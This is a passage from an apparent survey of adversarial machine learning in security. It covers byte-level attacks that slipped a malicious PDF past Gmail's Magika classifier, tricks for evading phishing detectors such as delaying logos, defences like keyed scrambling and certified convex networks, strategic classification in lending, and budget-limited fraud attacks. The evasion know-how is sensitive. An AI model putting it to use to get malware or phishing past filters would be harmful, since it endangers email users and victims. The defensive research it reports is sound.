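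The attack adapts a search method from attacks on language models. It calculates which bytes affect the verdict most, tries replacements for them, keeps the best one and repeats. It was tested on 1,130 files, ten of each type, by counting the bytes it had to change. When it could change any byte, changing five was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files.

Many of those files would no longer have opened, so the researchers restricted the search to blind spots, the parts of a file that programs ignore or that don't affect what the file does. They tested seven common formats, including PDFs, Word documents and Linux programs. Changing 13 bytes was now enough in 90% of cases, and with more changes the attack always succeeded. Keeping the files usable therefore made the attack only slightly harder, although Fratantonio and colleagues had expected this to be an obstacle.

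Thirteen bytes is a tiny part of a multi-megabyte file, but almost 1% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. As with the PDF attacks, the byte count is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, and Nasr and colleagues use it mainly to compare defences.

### From the model to Gmail

The 90% success rate applies to Magika alone. The paper's abstract says that evading Magika let the researchers send malware over Gmail, but they describe only one file that went through the whole system.

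That file was a malicious PDF. Gmail also checks file extensions. It blocks .exe files immediately and seems to send all .pdf files to the PDF scanner, however Magika classifies them. The researchers therefore had to remove the extension and fool other file-type tools as well as Magika. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account of theirs, and it opened correctly on Ubuntu Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension, which would make some recipients suspicious.

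It is hard to tell how much the misrouting contributed to this success. The researchers had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that the signature check wouldn't stop it. Gmail's PDF scanner might therefore have missed it even if it had received the file. The account of the test doesn't give Gmail's verdict on the same file, without its extension, before the attack on Magika. The researchers could have estimated how much malware the attack gets through by repeating that comparison for a few hundred files. The tests of deployed SMS filters gave such rates, though for much simpler products.

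### Hiding the deployed model

Google could deny attackers white-box knowledge by using a private model in Gmail and publishing a different one. An attacker can still try a transfer attack, which means training substitute models and hoping that whatever fools them also fools the private one. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows Magika's design and training code and can collect similar files, but doesn't have the private model's parameters.

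Simply retraining the model from a different random starting point helped at first. If the attacker prepared his files on one substitute and changed ten bytes, only 35% of them fooled the private model. But when he trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them together, his success approached that of a white-box attack. The researchers tried several other ways of making the private model different:

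| Defence | Effect on normal accuracy | How the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| A different network design | Little or none | Trains substitutes with varied designs |
| Reading bytes from secret positions | Little or none | Trains up to 4,096 substitutes and succeeds over 90% of the time |
| Adversarial training with up to 10 changed bytes | Falls from 99% to 97% | Changes more than 10 bytes |
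| Training the public model to respond differently from the private one | Little or none | Trains more substitutes in the same way |

Of these defenses, only adversarial training clearly reduced accuracy, which fell below 90% when the training examples had up to 15 changed bytes. Gmail and Google Drive use Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week, so if the test accuracy carried over, every lost percentage point would mean more than a billion additional mistakes a week. The attacker could also evade the model almost every time by changing more bytes than had been changed in the training examples.

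Keeping the positions the model reads secret failed because there are too few plausible choices. An attacker can train models for many of them, or send test files with shifted content to learn which positions the private model uses.

### A secret key in front of the network

The defence that worked best scrambles the bytes before the network reads them. It uses part of AES, a standard encryption method that works on blocks of 16 bytes and depends on a secret key. Magika's 1,536-byte input is split into 96 such blocks. Google trains the private network on scrambled files, so the network learns to recognise file types scrambled with one key.

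Full AES applies many rounds of scrambling, which would hide the patterns from the network as well as from the attacker. Nasr and colleagues therefore use a single round, which reduced accuracy only slightly and added less than a microsecond per file. Accuracy fell considerably with more rounds, and also with a variant in which each block's result also depends on the blocks before it. In the version they chose, the same 16 bytes always give the same result, so the network can still recognise a typical beginning of a PDF.

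An attacker can train substitute networks with their own keys, but changes that fool these substitutes are much less likely to fool a network with a different key. There are far too many possible keys to try.

### What the 75% means

Nasr and colleagues conclude that their defences can increase the classifier's robustness by 75%, even against an attacker with a lot of computing power. They don't define this percentage or say how many changed bytes it assumes. Their tests of the defence measured only whether the model identified file types correctly, so the figure can't mean that Gmail catches 75% more malware.

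The abstract gives a more useful figure, a 20% success rate for an attacker with large resources who changes 50 bytes. In the main test of this defence, the attacker trained 512 substitute models with different keys. Fratantonio and colleagues needed almost seven days to train the original Magika on one graphics card. At that speed, 512 models would take nearly ten years, although an attacker could shorten this by renting many cards or training on less data.

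A real attacker, however, can change more than 50 bytes. Most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 changes near the beginning of the file, and Nasr and colleagues found that enough random changes can fool even the defended model. An attacker who obtains the private model and its key can also attack it directly, with more success than a transfer attack. Someone without them could send many test files and keep whatever works. The 20% figure therefore measures resistance only to attacks prepared on other models.

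Jana and Shmatikov considered secrecy a weak defence because they had found dozens of flaws in commercial scanners without seeing their source code. Their objection applies more to the secret reading positions than to the secret key, because an attacker can't work out the key by trying a few plausible values. But they found the flaws by testing the scanners repeatedly, and a secret key doesn't prevent that either.

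### What Google did after the disclosure

The researchers say that Google deployed the one-round defence in Gmail before the study appeared, and that none of their attacks still work there. They also promised to publish the defence's code alongside Magika.

A month later, Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) presented a new version that supports more than 200 file types and has a rewritten engine. Neither the announcement nor the project page, Google's *Magika*, mentions the attack or the defence, though the page still says that Magika routes files for Gmail. The evidence that the defence is in use and works in Gmail therefore comes from the defence's designers.

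The defence also protects only operators who train a private model. Other organisations use the public version, which had more than a million downloads a month by November 2025. If they rely on it alone to route suspicious files, attackers still have white-box knowledge of the model that does the routing.

### A separate threat model for every step

Besides Magika, an attacker can target an earlier step, in which Gmail finds the attachments in a message. A security program and the recipient's mail program can parse a badly formed message differently. *Inbox Invasion* (Black Hat Asia, 2025) presents a method that searches systematically for such differences. *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (Chen, 2026) proposes rules to help mail services handle these messages safely.

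The attacker's aim and constraints change from one step to the next:

| Step | What the attacker wants | What must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Finding attachments | The scanner overlooks the attachment | The recipient's mail program still shows it |
| Checking for known patterns | The file matches none of them | The malware still works |
| Identifying the file type | The file goes to an unsuitable scanner | The recipient's computer still opens it |
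| Scanning for malware | The scanner passes the file as harmless | The malware still works |

Testing Magika alone made the attack look easier than it was, because Gmail's file extension checks could send a PDF to the right scanner even when Magika misidentified it. The attack would not have shown up at all in tests of just a PDF scanner. An operator could look for such routing gaps by running every scanner on a random sample of attachments and counting the malware that normal routing misses.

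The size of the gap in other email services is unknown. Gmail's use of extensions made the attack harder. Another provider might depend more on its file-type classifier, or might send every attachment to several scanners. Gmail has also changed since the study, so the results describe a version that no longer exists.

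## Phishing pages: changes that must still deceive a person

The attackers in the Gmail study only had to keep a file working on the recipient's computer, but a phisher also has to convince the recipient. If he copies a bank's login page and sends people links to the copy, for example, he gains nothing unless some of them believe it is real and type in their passwords.

The threat model from image research partly applies to phishing pages, because a person sees what the attacker changes. The victim of malware never looks at its bytes, but Gimenez and colleagues point out that a bank logo in a fraudulent message must still look genuine after the attacker has altered it to confuse a detector. Limiting the size of the change therefore makes more sense for a logo than for a program file, but only for what the victim sees, and researchers have to measure how much people notice.

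### One page, two threat models

A web page has a visible part, such as its text, logos and layout, and hidden code that tells the browser what to display. A detector may inspect either. The six questions from the beginning have these answers:

1. Who gains from which error? The phisher gains when his page passes. He gets nothing when a browser blocks the real bank.

2. What do honest users want, and do they adapt? Website owners want visitors to reach their pages. Few of them design for phishing detectors, but they often change their logos and layouts, which can confuse a detector by accident.

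3. What can the attacker change? He can change everything, because he builds the page. In the hidden code he can add, delete and rewrite as he likes. Changes to the visible part may cost him victims.

4. What must survive? The visible part must still persuade people that the page belongs to the brand. The code must still display that page and send him what they type.

5. What does each error cost? A missed page can cost someone their savings, while a false alarm drives customers away from a legitimate business. However, a missed page does no harm if the visitor recognises it, as Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, point out.

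6. How freely can he test? If the detector is part of a browser, he can test as often as he likes. If it runs on a security company's servers, he may never see its verdicts.

The third answer rules out a simple monotone detector for page code, since phishers can remove suspicious code as easily as they can add innocent code. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) demonstrates attacks that defeat code-based detectors by changing a page's code without changing how the page looks or works. *PhishLang* (2024), which presents a detector based on a small language model, adds that real phishers seldom target a particular detector and prefer changes that work against many.

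### Chrome's classifier in 2016

Google's Chrome browser runs a phishing classifier on the user's own computer, so anyone can obtain a copy and study it. In 2016, Bin Liang and colleagues reverse-engineered the classifier without inside knowledge and used what they learned to get phishing pages past it. A black-box attacker with a copy of the program and enough patience can therefore come close to white-box knowledge.

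Google has since added a neural network that classifies an image of the page. This makes changes to hidden code less useful, because the image shows only what the visitor sees. The detector still runs in the browser, though, so attackers still have a copy of it.

### What phishers change in practice

Many of the attacks in earlier sections use the gradient, a list of how strongly a detector's score responds to each feature, to calculate which change would lower the score most. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals do this too. They found no example in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, so they asked a security company for data from a phishing detector in use.

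In July 2022 alone, the detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages and left the decision to human experts. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. The researchers then examined 100 pages in which somebody seemed to have tried to evade the detector. Yuan and colleagues reprint the counts, of which these are the most common:

| Apparent trick | Pages |
|---|---|
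| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques have been known for decades. None of them requires knowledge of the model, and most would count as large changes when measured by a norm.

Some of the apparent tricks may not have been deliberate, since nobody asked the phishers what they intended. A blurred logo could just be a poor copy. The sample also probably misses the most successful attacks, because it came from pages the detector was unsure about and so excludes altered pages that the detector confidently passed. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

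In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past black-box detectors with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. But the winners were the last to submit a solution, and the third-place team was the first. Query counts leave out the hours people spend thinking, which may take more of an attacker's effort than the queries do.

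Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences against poorly informed attackers are worth having because such attackers are more common than well-informed ones. This is a reasonable correction to the usual white-box assumption, but it applies less well to a detector that anyone can download, since one skilled person can study the detector and sell the results to other attackers.

### Do people notice the changes?

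Yuan and colleagues tested how well altered pages deceive people. They trained a detector on features of page code, and it caught 98% of phishing pages with a false positive rate of 4%. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept versions that got past the detector. They also used some of the 100 pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had examined.

Two groups of 235 people in the United States each judged 15 screenshots of pages from well-known brands. One group saw ordinary phishing pages among the legitimate ones, and the other saw altered pages instead:

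| Phishing page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| New background image | 50% |
| Row of small images added at the bottom | 53% |
| Password visible as the user types | 56% |
| Real pages from the company's detector | 63% |
| Spelling mistakes added | 85% |

People noticed spelling mistakes but overlooked changes that alter far more of the image. Only 4% of the explanations that the researchers analysed for pages with new backgrounds mentioned the background. A norm would rank these changes in almost the reverse order, so it is a poor measure of which changes a phisher can make, even when the page must deceive a person.

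A phisher may also accept changes that people do notice. If a share p of his pages gets past the detector and a share d of visitors believes what they see, his success depends on p·d. With the detector above, an ordinary phishing page has p = 0.02 and d = 0.49, so p·d is about 1%. A misspelled page that is sure to pass has p = 1 and d = 0.15, so p·d is 15%. The misspellings lose him more than two thirds of the people who would have believed the ordinary page, but he still does far better overall. He can tolerate more noticeable changes when the detector catches more ordinary pages.

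These percentages come from an artificial situation. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, which probably made them more careful than at home, but they saw only screenshots without web addresses, and an address can give a page away. The real pages were not altered versions of the ordinary ones, so they may have been easier to recognise for reasons unrelated to evasion.

People catch some of the phishing that software misses. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues spent ten months collecting phishing messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies and were caught only when a recipient reported them. They needed special software to study the messages because phishers use cloaking, which shows the phishing page to likely victims and something harmless to automated scanners. A cloaked page can look perfect to its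 victim because the scanner never receives it.

### Detectors that look for a familiar logo

A copy of PayPal's login page needs PayPal's logo, but the phisher can't put the page on PayPal's own domain. Logo-based detectors use this contradiction. Yuan, Rado and colleagues, in *I can't recognize (yet)*, describe how they work:

1. The detector opens the page and takes a screenshot.
2. It finds the logo and compares it with a reference list. PhishIntention, a widely studied detector, has about 4,000 logos from 277 brands.
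3. If the logo is similar enough to one on the list, the detector checks whether the page is on a domain that belongs to the brand. If not, it flags the page.
4. If no logo matches, it passes the page.

The domain check resembles the check for trusted signatures in Incer and colleagues' malware detector, because an attacker can't easily obtain the legitimate domain or a trusted signature. The logo resembles the conserved features of malicious PDFs, which the attacker needs for the exploit to work. But a page without a logo can still deceive some people, whereas an exploit without those features fails.

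Step 4 keeps false positives low when companies redesign their logos, but a phisher who prevents a match escapes detection. Earlier researchers altered the logo, either by making small calculated changes or by generating a new logo that resembles the old one. Yuan and colleagues report that adversarial training can reduce the effect of such attacks.

Their own attack leaves the logo unchanged but delays it, so the detector takes its screenshot before the logo appears. Only three of the 24 papers they reviewed say when the screenshot is taken, and all three give about two seconds. They cite an average loading time of 7.2 seconds for web pages, so some detectors may miss logos even without an attack.

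The researchers collected 991 phishing pages in May 2025 for their tests. Without any attack, PhishIntention flagged only 125 of them, because the others imitated brands outside its list or were too recent for it. The researchers could fully reproduce 24 of the 125 on their own server. When at most a quarter of the logo was visible in the screenshot, all 24 pages got past PhishIntention and a similar detector, Phishpedia. PhishLLM, which uses a large language model to identify the brand, still caught about 30%. The model may be able to identify more brands than a fixed list contains, but not from a picture that leaves the logo out.

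VisualPhishNet, which compares whole screenshots instead of logos, seemed to resist the attack. It missed nine of the 24 pages before the attack and seven when the logo was invisible. Yuan and colleagues explain that without the logo, it sometimes matched the page to the wrong brand, one with a similar layout, and flagged the page because it wasn't on that brand's site either. They consider this an accident that an attacker could easily get around.

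They also showed delayed pages to 247 people who had not been told to expect phishing. Participants generally noticed something when an element took more than three seconds to load, but still trusted 70% of the altered pages. Slow pages are common, so a delay is a weak warning sign.

The human victim limits this attack, because the phisher has to delay the logo for longer than the detector waits but not so long that visitors give up. A detector on a company's server could take several screenshots over a longer period, but this would take more computing time and delay the verdict. Yuan and colleagues propose a browser extension that looks for elements designed to appear late. It runs on the visitor's computer, where it can inspect the page the visitor actually receives, but phishers can also study it there.

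### A certificate for one class only

A detector might also come with a proof that no small change to a flagged page can make it pass. Phishers only want flagged pages to pass, so the proof needn't cover legitimate ones. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) develops such certificates. They cover changes up to a certain size under a norm, whereas the certificates for program files in an earlier section limited how many bytes or which stretch an attacker could edit.

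The detector flags an item x if its score g(φ(x)) is above 0. The function φ extracts features and changes at most L times as fast as its input:

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

The function g is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl and never falls below any of its tangent lines.

Suppose there is only one feature z, and g(z) = z² − 0.4. An item with z = 1 scores 0.6, and the slope there is 2, so the tangent line at this point reaches zero when z has decreased by 0.6/2 = 0.3, at z = 0.7. The curve lies above the line, so no change smaller than 0.3 can make the item pass. The actual score at z = 0.7 is 0.09, and it reaches zero only near z = 0.63.

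With many features, the gradient ∇g takes the place of the slope and a tangent plane takes the place of the line. The same argument then gives

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g(φ(x)) · (φ(x + δ) − φ(x))

≥ g(φ(x)) − ‖∇g(φ(x))‖* ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

≥ g(φ(x)) − L‖∇g(φ(x))‖* ‖δ‖.

The first line holds because g is convex. The second assumes that the attacker moves the features in the worst direction, and ‖·‖*, called the dual norm, measures how steeply the plane falls in that direction. The third uses the limit on φ. The result is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

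r = g(φ(x)) / (L‖∇g(φ(x))‖*).

With a score of 0.6, a gradient norm of 2 and L = 1, r is 0.3, as in the example.

Raising the detection threshold to reduce false positives shrinks the certificate. If the detector flags only items that score above 0.2, the score in the example is 0.4 above the threshold, and r falls to 0.2.

The same formula doesn't work for items that the detector passes. An item with z = 0.5 scores −0.15, and the slope there is 1, so the tangent line reaches zero after a change of 0.15. But the curve rises faster than the line and reaches zero after about 0.13. A change of 0.14 would make the detector flag the item, even though the formula gives 0.15 as the safe limit. The tangent line gives a lower bound on the score, but protecting a legitimate page requires an upper bound. A designer can reverse the sign of the score to protect legitimate pages, but then the guarantee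 no longer covers phishing pages.

Pfrommer and colleagues build g as a neural network in which every layer after the first combines the previous layer's results with non-negative weights. The first layer may have negative weights, so the detector can count a feature as evidence of harmlessness, which a monotone detector can't do. This convex detector resists small changes in every direction, rather than changes of any size in one direction as a monotone detector does.

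### What the convex networks were tested on

None of the tests used phishing pages. In three of the four, networks had to distinguish small pictures of handwritten 3s from 8s, shirts from T-shirts, and cats from dogs. The fourth used malware files converted into grey images with one pixel per byte. Licences generally prevent researchers from sharing harmless commercial programs, so the network had to distinguish one malware family, Allaple.A, from 24 others. The malware test shows that the method can handle large inputs, but not that it can distinguish malware from harmless software.

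Pfrommer and colleagues compared their certificates with those from several other methods, setting the thresholds so that both classes had about equal accuracy. Measured by the 1-norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixels, their certificates were similar to or larger than the others on all four tasks. On the malware images, their certificates were about 100 times as large as those from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input. Their method also took only about 0.003 seconds per image, compared with nearly two minutes for smoothing.

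The results were weaker under other norms. Under the 2-norm, the certificates were generally slightly smaller than those from smoothing with one common type of noise. Under the ∞-norm, a network designed for that norm did better on the images of digits and clothes.

Convexity can also make a classifier much less accurate. Without additional features or altered training pictures, the network classified only 57.3% of new cat and dog pictures correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It classified only 73.4% correctly even on its training pictures. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that some convex network could classify all the training pictures correctly, so better training might help, but it wouldn't guarantee good results on new pictures.

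For a phishing detector, such a certificate would cover faint changes to a logo's pixels but not most of what phishers seem to do now, since cropping, removing or delaying a logo is a large change under any of these norms. Pfrommer and colleagues concede a similar limitation for malware, where reordering a few unrelated instructions can exceed the limit. The certificate would be more useful if phishers turned to small calculated changes, but they have little reason to while cruder methods work.

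### Ad blockers, where attackers want both errors

Visual ad blockers also judge how a page looks, but more people have an interest in their mistakes. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr et al., 2019) examines these blockers. Users want them to hide advertisements and nothing else. Advertisers want their advertisements to get past the blocker and still attract customers, so they would rather not disfigure them. Unlike phishers, they don't have to impersonate anyone, but advertising rules may require them to keep a label such as "sponsored", which the blocker can look for.

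The publisher, who runs the website, also wants the advertisements to pass, but he may want the blocker to remove harmless content too. If he places a harmless picture on the page that the blocker mistakes for an advertisement, he can infer from its disappearance that the visitor uses a blocker, and then refuse to show the article. The blocker runs in the visitor's browser, so he can obtain a copy and prepare such a picture in advance. A one-sided certificate could protect the blocker against slightly altered advertisements, but not against this decoy, because the certificate does not cover harmless content.

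## Lending and other decisions that honest people also try to influence

Creditworthy loan applicants and fraudsters may do the same things to get approved. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) note that even creditworthy Americans routinely take steps just to raise their credit scores, such as opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain period. So a lender who sees several new accounts can't conclude that the applicant is a fraudster.

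### A published rule and a paid response

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, call such behaviour gaming when it gives someone an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules. They model it as a game with two steps:

1. The lender publishes a rule f, which approves an application (f = 1) or refuses it (f = 0).
2. Each applicant sees the rule and decides whether to change the application. If x is the original application and v is what approval is worth, the applicant submits the version y that maximises v·f(y) − c(x, y), where c is the cost of the change.

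The lender wants its decision on y to be right for x, so it has to choose a rule that accounts for how applicants will respond. Early game-theoretic models of spam set a filter against an adversary, but a lender and a creditworthy applicant both gain from a correct approval. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about good students and good colleges.

Lenders often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable because the rules may leak, outsiders can often infer them from past decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure.

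### Moving the cutoff

Suppose people with a credit score of 600 or more repay their loans and those below 600 don't. Approval is worth 4 to every applicant, and 10 extra points cost 1. Applicants gain these points through tricks that don't make them more likely to repay.

If the lender sets the cutoff at 600, anyone with a score of at least 560 will raise it to 600 to get a loan, assuming that people who would only break even go ahead. The lender therefore moves the cutoff to 640. Someone at 599 would now need 41 more points, which would cost 4.1, so he doesn't try. Someone at 600 can just reach the new cutoff.

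The lender now makes every decision correctly, but an honest applicant at 610 has to spend 3 to get a loan that she would have received without spending anything if nobody gamed the score. Applicants below 600 spend nothing because approval would cost them more than it is worth, so at this cutoff the cost of gaming falls only on applicants who deserve a loan.

A lending rule hardened against manipulation can cost honest applicants money even when it classifies them correctly. By contrast, malware detection harms honest developers mainly through false alarms, for example when they pack their programs.

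Raising the cutoff works badly if a feature is very easy to change. Hardt and colleagues mention that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If parents would pay the price of 1,000 books for a school place, the school would have to raise its cutoff by 1,000 books. The parents of good students would then have to buy enough books to meet it, so the school would do better to ignore books.

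Finding the best rule is manageable when costs are separable, which means that they have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the lending example, c₁(x) is x/10 and c₂(y) is y/10. Applicants who game the rule choose the approved version with the lowest c₂, which is worthwhile if their own c₁ is high enough. Every rule, however complicated, therefore amounts to a cutoff on c₁, so the lender only has to find the best cutoff. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding rules that are only locally best, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

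Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, not on loans. The method did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were only roughly right.

### Who pays for a higher cutoff

Suppose that 10 points cost another applicant 2, perhaps because she has less money to spare. She can raise her score by only 20 points, from 615 to 635, so the lender refuses her, although she would have repaid the loan.

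The table shows the lowest original score with which each kind of applicant can get a loan:

| Cutoff | 10 points cost 1 | 10 points cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 560 | 580 |
| 620 | 580 | 600 |
| 630 | 590 | 610 |
| 640 | 600 | 620 |

No cutoff is right for everyone. A lender that sets it below 600 approves some people who won't repay, and one that sets it above 600 refuses some who would.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove a general version of this for two groups that differ in how easily they can game the lender's rule. They assume that the lender knows how hard gaming is for each group but has to use the same rule for both. The only mistakes a sensible rule then makes are approving unqualified people who can game it easily and refusing qualified people who can't.

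In the example, the sensible cutoffs run from 620 to 640. If both groups are equally large and their scores are evenly spread, each of these cutoffs produces the same number of mistakes. A lender that loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer would choose 640, so all the mistakes would fall on people with high costs.

Milli and colleagues measure the harm to honest people by what they call the social burden, the average amount that people who would repay have to spend to be approved, whether they spend it or give up. Suppose that creditworthy applicants have scores spread evenly from 600 to 700. At a cutoff of 620, the burden averages 0.2 for those with low costs and 0.4 for those with high costs. At 640, it averages 0.8 and 1.6, so the gap between the groups grows from 0.2 to 0.8.

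They prove that a lender that makes its decisions more accurate by allowing for gaming always increases this burden. They therefore recommend considering cutoffs between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate. For example, an aid organisation that helps disaster victims can't expect people in need to spend much on proving it, but it can't afford to help everyone who games the system. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) gives a training method that lets the designer control this trade-off.

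The proof assumes that two applications with the same chance of repayment are equally hard to imitate. This leaves out the option of dropping a feature that is easy to fake, as the school could do with the books. A lender with better features to choose from might become more accurate without raising the burden.

Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require 58 for a loan at the prime rate. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white ones. Raising the cutoff therefore increases the burden more for creditworthy Black borrowers than for creditworthy white ones, even if each extra point costs everyone the same. If points cost Black borrowers more, as the gap in wages suggests, the difference in burden grows faster as the cutoff rises. The study assumed these costs, so it shows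 who would bear more of the burden but not how large the burden is.

### Subsidies and audits

A lender could try to help by paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs. Hu and colleagues show that this can leave both groups worse off. In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 1 and approval is worth 1. People in the advantaged group qualify with a score of at least 0.4, and those in the disadvantaged group with at least 0.3.

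Without a subsidy, the lender's best cutoff is about 0.398. With this cutoff, the lender classifies every disadvantaged applicant correctly but wrongly approves advantaged applicants who score between 0.272 and 0.4. If the lender can offer a subsidy, it does best by paying about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raising the cutoff to about 0.546. It then wrongly refuses disadvantaged applicants who score between 0.3 and 0.348. Even the disadvantaged applicants it approves may pay more than before. By the example's cost formula, a disadvantaged applicant who scores 0.35 spends 0.47 without the subsidy and 0.99 with it.

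Subsidies don't always have this effect, and a lender can avoid it by offering the subsidy without tightening the rule. Hu and colleagues also prove that in some cases the lender and both groups would all prefer that nobody could change their features.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) draws attention to another tool, the risk of an audit. In the lending example, suppose the lender audits a quarter of the people it approves, and anyone it finds unqualified loses 8. This adds 2 to an unqualified applicant's expected cost, so he will buy at most 20 points, and the lender can lower the cutoff to 620. Every applicant in the table then gets the right decision. The honest applicant at 610 spends 1 instead of 3, and the one at 615 also spends 1 and gets her loan.

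Audits help in this example because only unqualified people bear the extra cost. But the lender must be able to find out who is unqualified, which it couldn't do from the application. Audits are therefore most useful for claims an investigator can check, such as an income or a job, and less useful for predicting whether someone will repay.

### Gaming a score or becoming creditworthy

In the examples so far, raising a score has not made anyone more likely to repay, but some ways of raising it do. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes gaming as changing one's features without changing the true label, here whether one will repay. Opening three unnecessary accounts to raise a score is gaming. Improvement changes the label too, as paying off a debt may do by making someone a safer borrower.

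A lender can influence whether applicants open new accounts or pay off debt. Suppose spending one unit of money on new accounts adds 10 points to an applicant's score, and spending it on paying off debt adds 6. Hu and colleagues show that, when costs are linear, people put their effort into whatever raises the score most for the money, so applicants will open accounts. If the lender halves the weight of new accounts, the same spending on them adds only 5 points, and applicants will pay off debt instead.

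A lender's rule can't encourage real improvement if faking it is easier. An applicant might borrow from a relative for a week so that his debt disappears from the credit report, and the lender can't reward real repayment without rewarding this trick as well. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is easier than every way of gaming the rule. It proposes a system with several levels in which people can be promoted or relegated over time, and argues that this can encourage improvement in the long run even when gaming is easier at first. One plausible reason is that people have to repeat some tricks before every review, whereas a real improvement may last.

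Improvement also changes which decisions are correct. If an applicant with a score of 590 pays off enough debt to become creditworthy, the lender should approve him, but a rule that treats every change as gaming is designed to refuse him. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) trains a classifier that allows for such changes. In its experiments, this classifier made the fewest errors whatever the amount of training data, and one designed only for gaming did better than one trained without accounting for people's responses. However, the experiments relied on the paper's own model of how people improve, which the paper acknowledges differs from the model behind a rival method.

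Milli and colleagues accept that a burden on honest people may be justified if it leads others to improve. Hu and colleagues warn that some groups can also make real improvements more easily than others, and that their advantage may then look deserved.

### Attackers with a budget

In payment fraud, it is easier to tell attackers from honest customers, but both still appear to the detector as rows in a table, with columns such as the amount, the type of card and the device. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that measuring changes with a norm makes little sense for such data. It is hard to say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a large change, and a fraudster cares only about what the switch costs and how much money he can steal if it works.

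They therefore replace the limit on distance with a limit on spending. If the attacker changes a transaction x into x', the cost c(x, x') is the sum of what he pays for each changed feature, and it may not exceed his budget ε. Raising a feature can cost more than lowering it, which a norm can't express. Kireev and colleagues assumed costs such as these for payments and home loans:

| Change | Assumed cost |
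|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 |
| Email domain | $0.20 |
| Type of payment card | $20 |
| Phone number on a loan application | $10 |
| Each extra dollar of income | $1 |
| Car ownership, transferred temporarily | $100 |
| Level of education, with a fake diploma | $1,000 |
| Credit score, moved halfway to the maximum | $10,000 |

The card price comes from online criminal markets. The last row represents piggybacking, in which someone pays a person with a good score to share a credit account. Each repetition costs the same but halves the remaining distance to the maximum, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

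A fixed budget still treats all frauds alike. No sensible criminal would buy a $20 card to get a $15 payment through, but he would for a $2,000 payment. Kireev and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who wants a profit of at least m from each success. If g(x) is what he gains, he can spend up to

c(x, x') ≤ g(x) − m.

Their attack changes one feature at a time, picking the change that moves the detector's score most per dollar. They tested it on a dataset of about 600,000 payments in which the attacker could change the device, email domain and card. With a budget of $10, it reversed 45% of the correct verdicts it was tested on, averaged over three kinds of model. Since $10 isn't enough to buy a card, these attacks changed only the device and email domain, which cost no more than 30 cents. With $30, the share rose to 57%. Against TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, nearly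 every attack could succeed, with an average profit of $125.

### Defending the payments worth attacking

The simplest defence is to remove every feature that the attacker can change. The table shows how accurate the models were with and without those features when nobody attacked:

| Task | All features | Changeable features removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding automated Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
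| Finding fraudulent payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting home-loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Removing the features an attacker could change solves the problem for Twitter accounts with almost no loss of accuracy. For home loans, the attacker could change 28 of the 33 features, and a model that uses only the other five is not much better than guessing.

For payments and loans, Kireev and colleagues therefore used adversarial training. In one version, the simulated attacker had the same budget for every item. In another, the budget for each item depended on what the attacker could gain from it, so training concentrated on the most valuable items.

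Training against a fixed budget works if the designer guesses the attacker's budget correctly. On payments, though, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the three features was better. On home loans, fixed-budget training gave little protection against a profit-seeking attacker, and training against a $4,000 budget increased the profit the attacker could make.

Profit-based training protected better against profit-seeking attackers at the same accuracy, and about equally well against attackers with fixed budgets. On home loans, a version that guarded only against profits of $1 million or more reduced the attacks' success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend profit-based training when the designer doesn't know the attacker's goal.

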